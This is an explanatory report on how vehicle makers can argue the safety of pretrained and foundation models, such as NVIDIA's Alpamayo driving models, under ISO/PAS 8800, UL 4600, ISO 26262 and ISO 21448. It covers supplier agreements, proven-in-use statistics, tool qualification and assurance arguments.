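# Pretrained and Foundation Models as Vehicle Components under ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

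## What are ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, and how do pretrained models get into vehicles?

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary documents that engineers use to argue that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to cover road vehicles that contain artificial intelligence. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 to cover cars and other machines that move without supervision.

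Car makers have begun to build on neural networks that other companies trained. A pretrained model is a network trained on broad data before the company using it adapts it to a task. A foundation model, such as a language model, is a large pretrained model for many tasks. The model provider is the organisation that trained the model. The integrator is the vehicle maker, robot maker or supplier that builds the model into a product and is responsible for the product's safety. The integrator has to justify the behaviour of a part whose training it did not run and may know little about.

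### Safety cases

Both documents are based on the safety case, which ISO calls an assurance argument. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

The scope statement of UL 4600 (UL, 2023) gives the example of a driverless car whose operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for) excludes snow. The company claims that the car is still acceptably safe, and its argument has two steps. If unforecast snow falls during a trip, the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane. Snow is also so rare where the car operates that the extra risk from an occasional stopped car is acceptable. Each step needs evidence, which might be braking trials on snow for the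 first and decades of weather records for the second.

Laying out the reasoning this way lets a critic question specific steps, such as whether the trials included ice or how often another driver hits a car that has stopped in its lane in a snowstorm. The example also shows that a company cannot dismiss a condition just by excluding it, because UL 4600 requires the company to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

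### The older standards: faults and functional insufficiencies

Vehicle makers already had two safety standards for electronics before ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 appeared. The older one, ISO 26262, covers random hardware faults in the electronics, such as a failing memory chip, and systematic faults, such as a programming mistake. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), for exposure, or how likely the car is to be in a situation where the event matters (E1 to E4), and for controllability, or how easily the people involved can avert harm (C0 to C3). Together these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the published table reduces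 to a sum of the class numbers, where ten gives D, nine C, eight B and seven A. Anything lower falls under "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good practice is enough. For example, an airbag that fires unprompted is rated D, and the loss of both rear lights is rated A.

A neural network fits this scheme badly because it can miss a pedestrian even when there is no fault in its code or chips.

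ISO 21448 deals with harm of that kind, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers foreseeable misuse by drivers and functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what a system can do that may cause harm even though nothing has broken. A typical example is a camera that cannot make out an obstacle in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, judge the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion (for instance, that the new function must prevent more harm than it causes), and break that criterion down into targets for testing in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads.

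Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give an example in which a fault analysis and an analysis under ISO 21448 rate the risks of the same feature differently. The feature allows hands-off driving at SAE Level 2, where the driver remains responsible for the car. The fault analysis rated unintended activation QM, the lowest rating, because the driver can take over. But a learned perception component may wrongly conclude that the car is on a suitable road, and the driver then lets go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. The ISO 21448 analysis rated that hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which is enough to require further assessment of the remaining risk. The example is based on analysis rather than crash records, but it shows that a low fault rating for a learned component does not establish that the component is harmless.

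ISO 21448 covers a neural network's mistakes, but learned components cause trouble earlier, when somebody has to write down what correct behaviour would be. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats this as a central problem. Nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. The training data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Networks also learn accidental patterns in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Mathematical proof helps little because the available methods cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing.

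### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800 to adapt two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to machine learning. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this shifts the emphasis of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses the example of a network that estimates how much charge a battery holds. For that network, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough, with ISO 26262 covering the conventional electronics and ISO/PAS 8800 covering the AI system and its models. A function that depends on complex sensors such as cameras also needs ISO 21448.

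According to its scope statement, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in any series-production road vehicle except mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO's vehicle electronics subcommittee (TC 22/SC 32) is responsible for the document. ISO's public preview lists clauses on safety management, assurance arguments, the derivation of safety requirements, the choice of architecture and development measures, and data.

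A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a lighter document than a full International Standard. ISO publishes one to meet an urgent market need, based on consensus within a working group or an outside organisation. Within six years, ISO must convert it into an International Standard or withdraw it. ISO must make that decision for ISO/PAS 8800 by the end of 2030, and has already marked the text for revision.

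The preview also shows a clause on requirements for conformity and another on evaluating the assurance argument. ISO does not certify anyone, so checking conformity is up to the company and any customer or hired assessor who insists on it.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. If that is right, an integrator may have to judge another company's model without a firm numerical target.

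### UL 4600

UL 4600 grew out of a talk that Mike Wagner of the safety firm Edge Case Research gave at a UL event on 26 April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a standard with him. Phil Koopman, of the same firm and Carnegie Mellon University, became the standard's lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts voted to approve the text after hundreds of comments. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, which tells this history, lists panel members from Argo AI, Aurora, Intel, Nissan, Uber, an insurer, the US Department of Transportation and several universities.

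UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, argument and evidence that the "item" is acceptably safe to deploy. The item is the vehicle plus everything else that contributes to its safety. The standard contains no test. It requires a few specific work products, such as a log of hazards, but no particular design process, sensor or algorithm. Most of the text consists of requirements, each followed by "prompt elements", which are things to consider, such as lightning strikes or black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each prompt is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and a company need only act on those that matter for its product. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

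The second edition followed on 15 March 2022, with revised requirements for the safety case, hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2022). The third, published on 17 March 2023, added examples for driverless trucks. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's catalogue still labelled it "Most recent" (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023).

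Conformity requires a self-assessment by the company, followed by an independent assessment. The independent assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman recommends an outside firm. The process does not produce a certificate, and the company does not have to disclose the result. Outsiders therefore usually cannot find out whether a vehicle conforms, let alone how good the argument was.

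The scopes of the two documents overlap only in part. UL 4600 assumes that no human supervises the driving, and it does not cover whether a driver can supervise well or take over in time. It therefore omits much of what determines the safety of a Level 2 car, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to such a car in full. UL's *Intent and key principles* extends UL 4600 to autonomous mining and farming machines and light drones, which fall outside ISO/PAS 8800 because they are not series-production road vehicles.

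Binding rules have developed separately from ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that on 24 June 2026 a UN agency announced the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. From January 2027, manufacturers will have to test rigorously, open their safety management to audit, monitor their vehicles continuously and record data.

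### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers and trains it on a very large, general body of data, such as web text or captioned photographs. In the most common method for language models, the provider hides the next word of a passage, has the network predict it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can do many things that nobody listed in advance. Fine-tuning then continues the training on data for a particular task, usually far less of it. This saves the integrator most of the cost of training, but the integrator also inherits whatever the network learned from the general data, including behaviors that the integrator's smaller dataset may never reveal.

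There can be several such stages, involving several companies. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. NVIDIA had trained Cosmos-Reason for robots and vehicles on 3.7 million questions and answers about images. About 24,700 of the video samples dealt with driving, and they included reasoning taken from DeepSeek-R1, a language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. NVIDIA then fine-tuned the network on written explanations that link what the cameras show to a driving decision. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an output, receives a score, and shifts toward outputs that score well. Another large model supplied some of the scores. A car maker that fine-tuned Alpamayo-R1 again would be building on all of these stages.

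### The routes into a vehicle

Pretrained models enter vehicles least conspicuously through the vision backbone, the part of an image network that turns pixels into a compact description of edges, textures and shapes. Engineers can take a backbone that someone else trained on general photographs, attach a small new network that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, and fine-tune the combination on road scenes. The car then carries the provider's parameters, somewhat altered, at the bottom of its perception system. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic emergency braking all depend on this layer, and that its components often have only the QM rating.

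Other pretrained models are used in development but never installed in the vehicle. In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a large driving model, and OmniDreams, which generates realistic driving scenes so that developers can simulate rare events. Alpamayo 2 Super can drive in simulation too, but NVIDIA also offers it as a tool for labelling recorded clips, critiquing other models and distillation, in which developers train a small model to reproduce a large model's outputs and install the small one in the vehicle. On 8,000 internal clips, an NVIDIA judge model scored the automatic labels' similarity to human experts' labels at 0.652, against 0.450 for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model. The same post reports the same two figures for a question-answering test, so one pair may be a mistake. Either way, the labels differ noticeably from the experts' labels, and wrong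 labels can introduce errors into a model that is installed in the vehicle. ISO's scope statement for ISO/PAS 8800 excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, which may leave an integrator with little help on this problem.

A vision-language model can also run alongside the driving software and interpret the scene for it. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, can output "meta-actions", short decisions such as yield, stop or change lanes, which a conventional planning program turns into movement. Integrators have some reason to consider models that were not designed for cars, because GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's own benchmark for reasoning about driving scenes, higher than Alpamayo 2 Super's 0.433.

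In the most ambitious route, the pretrained model does the driving itself. A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs driving or robot actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, then uses that reasoning to help produce a path for roughly the next six seconds. The path has 64 points, ten per second, each with a position and a heading. A special decoder computes the path as accelerations and curvatures so that the car can physically follow it. NVIDIA says the design accepts "any off-the-shelf VLM backbone", so a developer could replace the pretrained base with another provider's. Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research model that NVIDIA cites as a forerunner, also adapted a general multimodal language model to understand scenes and predict paths.

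NVIDIA publishes enough about the Alpamayo family to show which part of each model came first and which came later.

| Model | Pretrained base | Added for driving | Place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 (2025) | Cosmos-Reason | Path decoder, fine-tuning on explained decisions, reinforcement learning | Test car on city streets; 99 milliseconds per decision |
| Alpamayo 2 Super (June 2026) | Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, 32 billion parameters | Path decoder with 2 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | Development: labelling, teaching, evaluation |
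| Alpamayo 2 Edge (November 2026) | Cosmos 3 Edge, 2 billion parameters | Path decoder, reinforcement learning in simulation | NVIDIA's in-car computer; 160 to 190 milliseconds |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 2.6 metres in 190 milliseconds, which is one reason the larger models are not run onboard.

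All the performance figures are NVIDIA's own. In simulation, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only predicted paths. The gain from Alpamayo 1.5 Nano to the larger Alpamayo 2 Super was smaller. The simulated driving score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13, with overlapping margins of error, and the path prediction error was nearly the same, at 0.916 metres for Nano and 0.911 for Super.

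In these examples NVIDIA trained both the base model and the driving model, and the car maker joins only after that. Mercedes-Benz is the clearest case so far. In October, Anderson (2026) reported in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* that the company is adopting NVIDIA's Drive AGX platform to help it reach Level 4. Finance.ua adds in *Mercedes та Nvidia створять ШІ для безпілотних авто* that the partnership is to last about ten years, that Alpamayo will help the cars assess situations and choose actions, and that Mercedes has given no date for series production. Smaller companies need no such partnership, because NVIDIA's licence for Alpamayo 2 Super allows anyone to fine-tune the model, redistribute it commercially and sell products containing distilled versions. In December NVIDIA (2026) published instructions for steering robots with Alpamayo.

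In the remaining route, the car sends the driver's spoken request to a language model on a provider's servers and receives the answer as speech or as a command to one of its functions. The integrator may never hold the model's parameters, and the provider can change the model without touching the vehicle. A command that affects only the radio has little bearing on safety, but if the command affects the car's movement, delay is itself a hazard. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an appraisal of language models in cars, bases its example safety argument on steering that comes too late. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle but covers the vehicle's interactions with it where these can affect safety. UL 4600, by contrast, counts off-board functions that help control the vehicle, such as a route planner in the cloud, as part of the item, so the safety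 case has to cover them too.

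## How did vehicle safety rules handle bought-in components before machine learning?

A braking controller may come from one supplier, its chip from a second and its operating system from a third, but the vehicle maker is still responsible for the safety of the car. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, gives the maker several ways to handle bought-in parts. It can order a part under an agreement that divides the safety work, buy one that the supplier developed against assumed requirements, qualify existing software itself, or use a part's long record on the road as evidence of safety. The standard also has a procedure for the tools that engineers use to build the software. All of these methods depend on a written description of what the part should do and on somebody noticing when the part changes. Pretrained models change often and have at best a partial description.

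### The agreement between customer and supplier

When a vehicle maker orders a component built to its own requirements, such as a braking controller, the maker and the supplier must comply jointly with ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018). They agree who is responsible for what, from the first concept until the car leaves service, and record this in a development interface agreement. They also agree which documents to exchange, such as safety analyses and review reports.

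Before placing the order, the maker evaluates whether the supplier can develop something of comparable complexity and ASIL. It can look at the supplier's quality management, past performance or earlier safety assessment results. The supplier has the same duties towards its own subcontractors. A separate clause sets out the process for later changes to the controller, from request through analysis and evaluation to documented implementation.

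ISO 26262 is not law, so the supplier's obligations come mostly from the contract. Most contracts with automotive electronics suppliers explicitly require compliance, according to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association.

A car maker usually has no such control over a model provider. The provider chose the data and trained the network before the car maker was involved, without an ASIL to meet, and most of its customers do not build vehicles. A company that downloads an open model gets a licence and perhaps some documentation. Mercedes-Benz is better placed because of its long partnership with NVIDIA, and the two could write an agreement covering the driving model. But the base model underneath may predate the contract, and it would then be too late to agree on how to collect its training data.

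Part 8 exempts off-the-shelf software, giving communication stacks, operating systems and software libraries as examples, but only if the software has passed a qualification or its supplier developed it as a "safety element out of context".

### Safety elements out of context

A safety element out of context is a part that a supplier develops against assumed requirements, before it knows which product will use the part. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) includes examples for a whole system, a hardware component and a software component. Operating systems are a typical case, according to the chip maker Renesas. The supplier does not know whether its operating system will run a braking controller or a seat heater, so it writes down the requirements it expects customers to have, for example that a low-integrity task can never overwrite a critical task's memory. It then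 develops and verifies the operating system against those requirements, up to an ASIL that it chooses.

The supplier writes the safety case for the assumed requirements and gives the customer the software and a safety manual. The manual lists "assumptions of use", the conditions the customer must meet for the safety claim to hold. One condition for an operating system might be that the processor has a working memory protection unit.

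Most of the remaining work falls to the integrator. According to ZVEI, the integrator compares the assumed requirements with those it derived from its own car, makes sure that every assumption of use holds, and carries out the checks that the manual prescribes. If the requirements or assumptions do not match, it has to add its own safety measures or choose another product. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* adds tests on the actual hardware to confirm that the software behaves as it did in the supplier's laboratory. A certificate from an outside assessor can help with this analysis, but Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification* stresses that the integrator must still do it. Microchip's safety manual for its devices likewise requires integrators to fulfil every assumption it lists.

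The method was awkward in practice from the start. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012), published soon after the first edition of ISO 26262, described problems in passing safety requirements between car maker, first-tier supplier and chip company. New versions also add work, because the safety case covers the release that the supplier verified. An integrator that installs a later release has to check the assumptions in the manual again.

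Of the arrangements in ISO 26262, this one looks the most natural for a model provider, who also does not know the car. The provider could state its assumptions about cameras, image sizes or lighting. Fine-tuning is harder to accommodate. Part 8 of the standard allows project-specific modifications to such an element if the element's specification covers them. An operating system's specification can list the settings that a customer may change and the effect of each. But fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce every output, in ways that depend on the customer's data, and a provider cannot specify the result for data it has never seen. After fine-tuning, the provider's test results no longer describe the network in the car.

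Unused functions cause a second problem. A general-purpose operating system contains features that a braking controller does not need, and ISO 26262 accepts them if the integrator can ensure that they stay inactive. ZVEI suggests monitoring the program's control flow, having the compiler remove unused code, and testing that the application calls only the intended functions. A foundation model has far more unneeded abilities than an operating system, and none of these methods can disable them. The same parameters help recognise a cyclist and write a poem, so there is no separate function to leave uncalled. An integrator can filter the model's inputs and outputs, but that is a weaker guarantee than deleting code.

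### Qualifying software that already exists

Part 8 of ISO 26262 allows the use of software that was not developed with the standard in mind, through the qualification of software components. This process has two stages, specifying the qualification and then verifying it. The supplier may deliver little beyond the code and its documentation, and the integrator produces the safety evidence.

An integrator using a mathematical library in a braking controller, for example, can specify that the square-root function must reject negative numbers and return a result within a given error for every input in a given range. The integrator can then test the edges of the range and many points between them. If a test fails, someone corrects the code. If the library's author issues a new version, the old test results remain valid only for the functions that did not change.

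For a network that recognises pedestrians, the nearest thing to a specification is the training data, which the provider holds. The integrator can still write a requirement for the output. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, gives the example that the system shall detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. This requirement is clear, but no current perception system meets it every time, and enough testing will always find a violation.

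The BMW paper describes this as the most significant obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving, because the standard is based on engineers resolving every error they identify. A programmer can repair the square-root function without changing the rest of the library, but retraining a network on the missed pedestrian changes the whole network a little and may lose detections that used to work. The integrator therefore has to accept some rate of error and argue statistically that it is low enough. ISO 26262 has such arguments for random hardware failures, but according to the paper it does not deal well with uncertainty in what a component can do.

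### Proven in use

ISO 26262 does let a maker argue statistically about a complete component, including its software, through the proven-in-use argument. This argument replaces evidence about how engineers developed a part with evidence about how it behaved on the road. Schlummer's German doctoral thesis, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise für eine Proven-in-Use-Argumentation in der Automobilindustrie* (2012), explains the rules and their arithmetic. It uses the 2010 draft of the standard, so the figures below come from that draft. The 2018 edition keeps clauses on the candidate part, modifications to it and field data.

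The candidate can be a control unit, a piece of software or even an algorithm. The maker needs its specification, the safety goals that apply to it with their ASILs, and field records. The maker adds up the operating hours of every car that contains the part, and each unit must have been in operation for at least a year. It then counts the incidents that came from the part and had the potential to violate a safety goal, whether or not anyone was hurt.

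How many hours are enough depends on the ASIL. For ASIL D, the maker has to show a rate below 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour, with a confidence of 70%. If incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The maker needs a T so long that a part with the forbidden rate would have produced at least one incident with a probability of 70%, leaving a 30% chance of none:

e^(−λT) = 0.3, so T = −ln(0.3)/λ = 1.204/λ

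With λ = 10⁻⁹, T comes to about 1.2 billion hours, which matches the draft's own table. When incidents have occurred, the general formula is T = χ²/(2λ), where χ² is the 70% point of the chi-squared distribution with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom and f is the number of incidents. Schlummer tabulates the resulting multipliers, which give these totals:

| ASIL | Rate to stay below, per hour | Hours with no incident | Hours with one incident | Hours with four incidents |
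|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 24 million | 59 million |
| B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 240 million | 590 million |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 5.9 billion |

A single incident therefore doubles the hours the maker needs. The confidence level matters as much. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* works through the same calculation for industrial equipment at 95% confidence, which raises the multiplier from 1.2 to 3.0. At that level, ASIL D would take 3 billion hours. The draft also relaxed the requirement by allowing an interim claim at three times the normal rate for parts with no incidents so far. By the same formula, an interim claim for ASIL D takes about 400 million hours. Schlummer points out that the draft gave no reason for the factor of three.

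These numbers are large but reachable for a mass-produced braking controller. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the fleet drives 400 million hours annually and reaches the ASIL D figure in three years. However, Schlummer doubts the assumption of a constant failure rate, because complex electronic components often fail more early in their life.

The draft rules require the maker to analyse every change to the design or implementation, including software corrections and new development tools. Installing the part in a new place or updating a neighbouring component counts as a change to the part's surroundings. Changes to calibration data count as changes to the part itself if they can affect a safety goal.

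That last rule matters for pretrained models because a network's parameters are a very large set of calibration numbers, and fine-tuning changes them. If the maker of the million cars updates its driving model every six months, each version collects 200 million hours, a sixth of what ASIL D requires, and no version reaches the one-year minimum. ASIL B needs only 120 million hours, which the fleet would collect in under four months, but each version would still fall short of one year. The maker could freeze the model for three years to meet ASIL D, but it would then be selling an old model. NVIDIA, for example, brought out a new generation of its driving models between 2025 and June 2026.

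The 2010 draft included widely used commercial products that were not intended for cars among the possible candidates, so a provider might cite the enormous use that its general model already has. The maker would still have to analyse the move to steering as a change, because answering questions on a telephone is a different operating situation. Hours of use are also a poor measure for a network whose errors depend on its inputs, since a billion hours on dry motorways provide little evidence about snow. The method also counts only incidents that the manufacturer can observe, so the records may omit a cyclist whom the network missed but the driver saw in time.

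### Confidence in software tools

ISO 26262 treats tools separately because they are not installed in the car, although their errors can end up in it. According to ZVEI, engineers grade each tool on its impact and on how likely a malfunction is to be detected. Impact is TI1 if there is an argument that a malfunction cannot introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Detection ranges from TD1 (high likelihood) to TD3 (low). A tool graded TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no further work. Other tools get level 2 or 3, and the company has to qualify them.

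The grade depends on how a company uses the tool. A program that translates a model of the braking function into C code gets level 3 if nobody tests the code systematically. The same program gets level 1 if engineers verify the code fully or compare it with code generated by a second program. Removing the second program would invalidate a level 1 grade based on that comparison. The tool vendor can supply analyses and test suites, but the company must do the grading and repeat it when its process changes. If a tool needs qualification, the company can use evidence of a structured development process, development under a safety standard, confidence from earlier use, or validation of the tool.

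Pretrained models fall under tool qualification when developers use them to label training images or critique another model's driving. A labelling model has tool impact class TI2 because its errors can reach the driving network. If people check every label, the model gets tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification, but it saves hardly any labour. If they check only a small sample, confidence in detecting its errors is medium or low, and the model must be qualified. The integrator usually cannot document how the provider developed the model, so the remaining option is to validate it against labels by human experts and repeat this for each new version.

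A second model is an inexpensive cross-check, but its agreement with the first proves little if both are likely to make the same mistakes. ZVEI reasons that two code generators are unlikely to fail in the same way, which holds when different teams wrote them from scratch. Two large models trained on much the same web data may well make the same mistake on the same image.

### Which software methods carry over to machine learning

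Even if the paperwork between companies worked, engineers would still need methods for checking the network itself. ISO 26262 recommends dozens of methods for ordinary software, graded by ASIL, and early research tried to determine which of them suit neural networks. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 was derived, had recommended against using artificial intelligence.

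The best-known result comes from Salay and colleagues, who concluded that about 70% of the methods ISO 26262 highly recommends for individual software units apply to machine learning, either directly or after adaptation. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) reviews this work and cautions that the count covers whether a method can be applied, not how well it finds the new kinds of failure that networks have. For example, a code review of a network is easy to carry out and will find errors in the code, but those errors are rarely the cause of a network's failures.

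Salay's analysis also assumed that a network replaces a single software unit. Henriksson and colleagues made the same assumption and proposed changes to training, the model's sensitivity, and the design of test cases. Radlak and colleagues disagreed and wanted the machine-learning work to begin at the level of the whole vehicle function. Using a lane-detection system as the example, they mapped new tasks, such as setting dataset requirements, onto the documents that ISO 26262 already requires. But they covered only supervised learning and excluded networks that steer directly from sensor data. Vision-language-action models are much closer to the excluded systems than to the ones they covered.

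Neural networks lack the traceability of conventional software. In a braking controller, an engineer can trace the requirement to release pressure when a wheel locks to particular lines of code and their tests. A neural network's code consists mostly of general routines for multiplying matrices, which are the same whatever the network is used for. No line of code corresponds to stopping for pedestrians, and nobody can point to a parameter that does. This may matter less than it seems. Kuwajima and colleagues, whose analysis Radlak and colleagues summarise, concluded that the missing requirements and the lack of robustness harm quality most, and ranked the missing design specification and poor interpretability lower. If they are right, a provider that made the inside of its model open to inspection would solve the less serious problem.

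Later work has moved towards adding new methods rather than adapting the old ones. The National Academies said that traditional approaches such as code analysis, model checking and requirements tracing may not be sufficient for learned components, and expected greater reliance on measuring a model's uncertainty and monitoring the model while it runs.

### Containing a part that nobody can verify

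One older approach under ISO 26262 is to keep software of unknown quality away from anything critical. A ZVEI guideline describes designs in which ordinary third-party software shares a computer with safety-related software. The integrator must show that the ordinary software cannot corrupt the safety-related software's memory, delay its execution or disrupt its communication. The integrator then does not need to know how the supplier developed the ordinary software. A language model that only chooses music could be used in a car on these terms. The guideline rules out such software for safety-related functions, so separation is not enough for a model that steers the car.

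For steering, the integrator can put a simple, verifiable part between the model and the wheels. The BMW paper, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, uses the example of lane keeping. A driver cannot control a violent swerve even with both hands on the wheel, so the hazard is rated ASIL D. A limiter on the steering force prevents it without any perception. The driver can usually correct the gentle errors that remain, so an acceptable target for the lane-keeping function might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which ordinary road tests can demonstrate. This argument holds regardless of who trained the network, but it fails at Level 3, where the driver is no longer watching and a gentle drift out of the lane can be as deadly as a swerve.

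A limiter or monitor also has to catch every dangerous failure of the part behind it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies this approach to a network that estimates battery charge. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate before the battery can overheat. Standard ISO 26262 techniques, such as deliberately injecting faults, are enough to test the monitor. Some failures still had to be addressed in the network itself, including an estimate that sticks at a plausible value or is always slightly off, and the paper uses ISO/PAS 8800 for those.

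## What does ISO/PAS 8800 require when someone else trained the model?

The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause for models that another company trained, so an integrator has to apply the general clauses to them. The integrator can do most of the required work on the model's behaviour, such as writing safety requirements, testing and monitoring, but far less of the required work on data and training, because the provider usually finished that before the car project began.

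ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, but a free worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), restates many of the requirements. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, wrote it for BSI, the British standards body, and notes that it does not address every requirement. The example applies the requirements to a network that finds traffic signs in a self-driving car's camera images. Its developer collects and labels its own images, so an integrator that buys a sign detector can compare its own position, step by step, with compliance by a company that controls the data.

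### What counts as an AI model

Jama Software (2025) lists clauses 7 to 15 as normative, meaning they contain the requirements. The eight annexes only give advice. ISO explains in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. The document focuses instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. This gives an integrator some room to justify an unusual development history if it can find evidence.

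ISO/PAS 8800 applies to a model that a provider trained in its own data centre if the model runs in the vehicle and has some bearing on safety. The document excludes AI development outside the vehicle, but ISO gives the trained AI model as an example of an element within the vehicle. A sign detector with a bought-in backbone is therefore in scope, while a language model on a provider's servers is not. A company can still use the document as a reference for an out-of-scope model if no safety guidance exists for that model's own field. A model has a bearing on safety if it performs a safety-related function or acts as a safety mechanism for something else.

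An integrator also has to decide whether the pretrained model is a component, a development framework or a tool. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (the battery study) defines an AI system as containing one or more AI components. A component can be an AI model, which draws inferences from an input, or a processing step before or after the model. The paper's example of an AI model is a trained deep network with its weights. Ordinary code inside an AI system stays under ISO 26262, so in the sign detector, ISO 26262 would cover the code that resizes the images and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network.

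A pretrained model installed in the car is therefore an AI model, and so a component. It needs safety requirements, data suited to those requirements, tests and a safety analysis. Clause 15 covers development frameworks (the software libraries engineers use to build and train networks) and tools such as labelling programs and simulators. For these, the integrator mainly has to show that it can trust their results, so calling the model a tool would save it a lot of work.

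Fine-tuning makes the classification harder. Much of what the provider's training produced is still in the car, especially if the integrator left some layers unchanged, but the integrator could claim that only the fine-tuned network is the AI model and that the provider's parameters were just a starting point for training. The definitions do not settle this, and Hawkins's example, which also starts from an older network, does not address it directly.

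### Safety management and the assurance argument

Clause 7 sets requirements for managing AI safety and includes a reference lifecycle. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the lifecycle as a repeated sequence that starts with the assurance argument and safety requirements, followed by data management, model development, testing and monitoring on the road. Before collecting any images, a developer following this sequence decides which signs the car must recognise.

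Most of a bought-in model's training happens before the integrator sets any requirements. The integrator can still follow the lifecycle from model selection onward by setting requirements, comparing candidate models against them, fine-tuning one, testing it and repeating the process. But repeating these steps can change only the fine-tuning, not the pretraining. If a weakness comes from pretraining and further fine-tuning does not remove it, the integrator has to choose another model or relax the requirements. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, by researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, describes this as a break with the industry's practice of following a learned component from data collection to testing.

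Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, including the categories of evidence, the use of numerical targets alongside qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Hawkins divides his argument into five parts, which cover the requirements the car places on the AI system, the requirements for the network, the data, the trained model, and the test results.

Annex B offers an example argument structure. The contents list of ISO's August 2024 final draft describes it as a pattern for supervised machine learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers. This pattern suits an integrator that fine-tunes a sign detector on labelled images, but it suits the pretraining of a language model less well because nobody labels that data. The draft's annex also has examples of "assurance claim points", places in the argument where the writer gives reasons for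 trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

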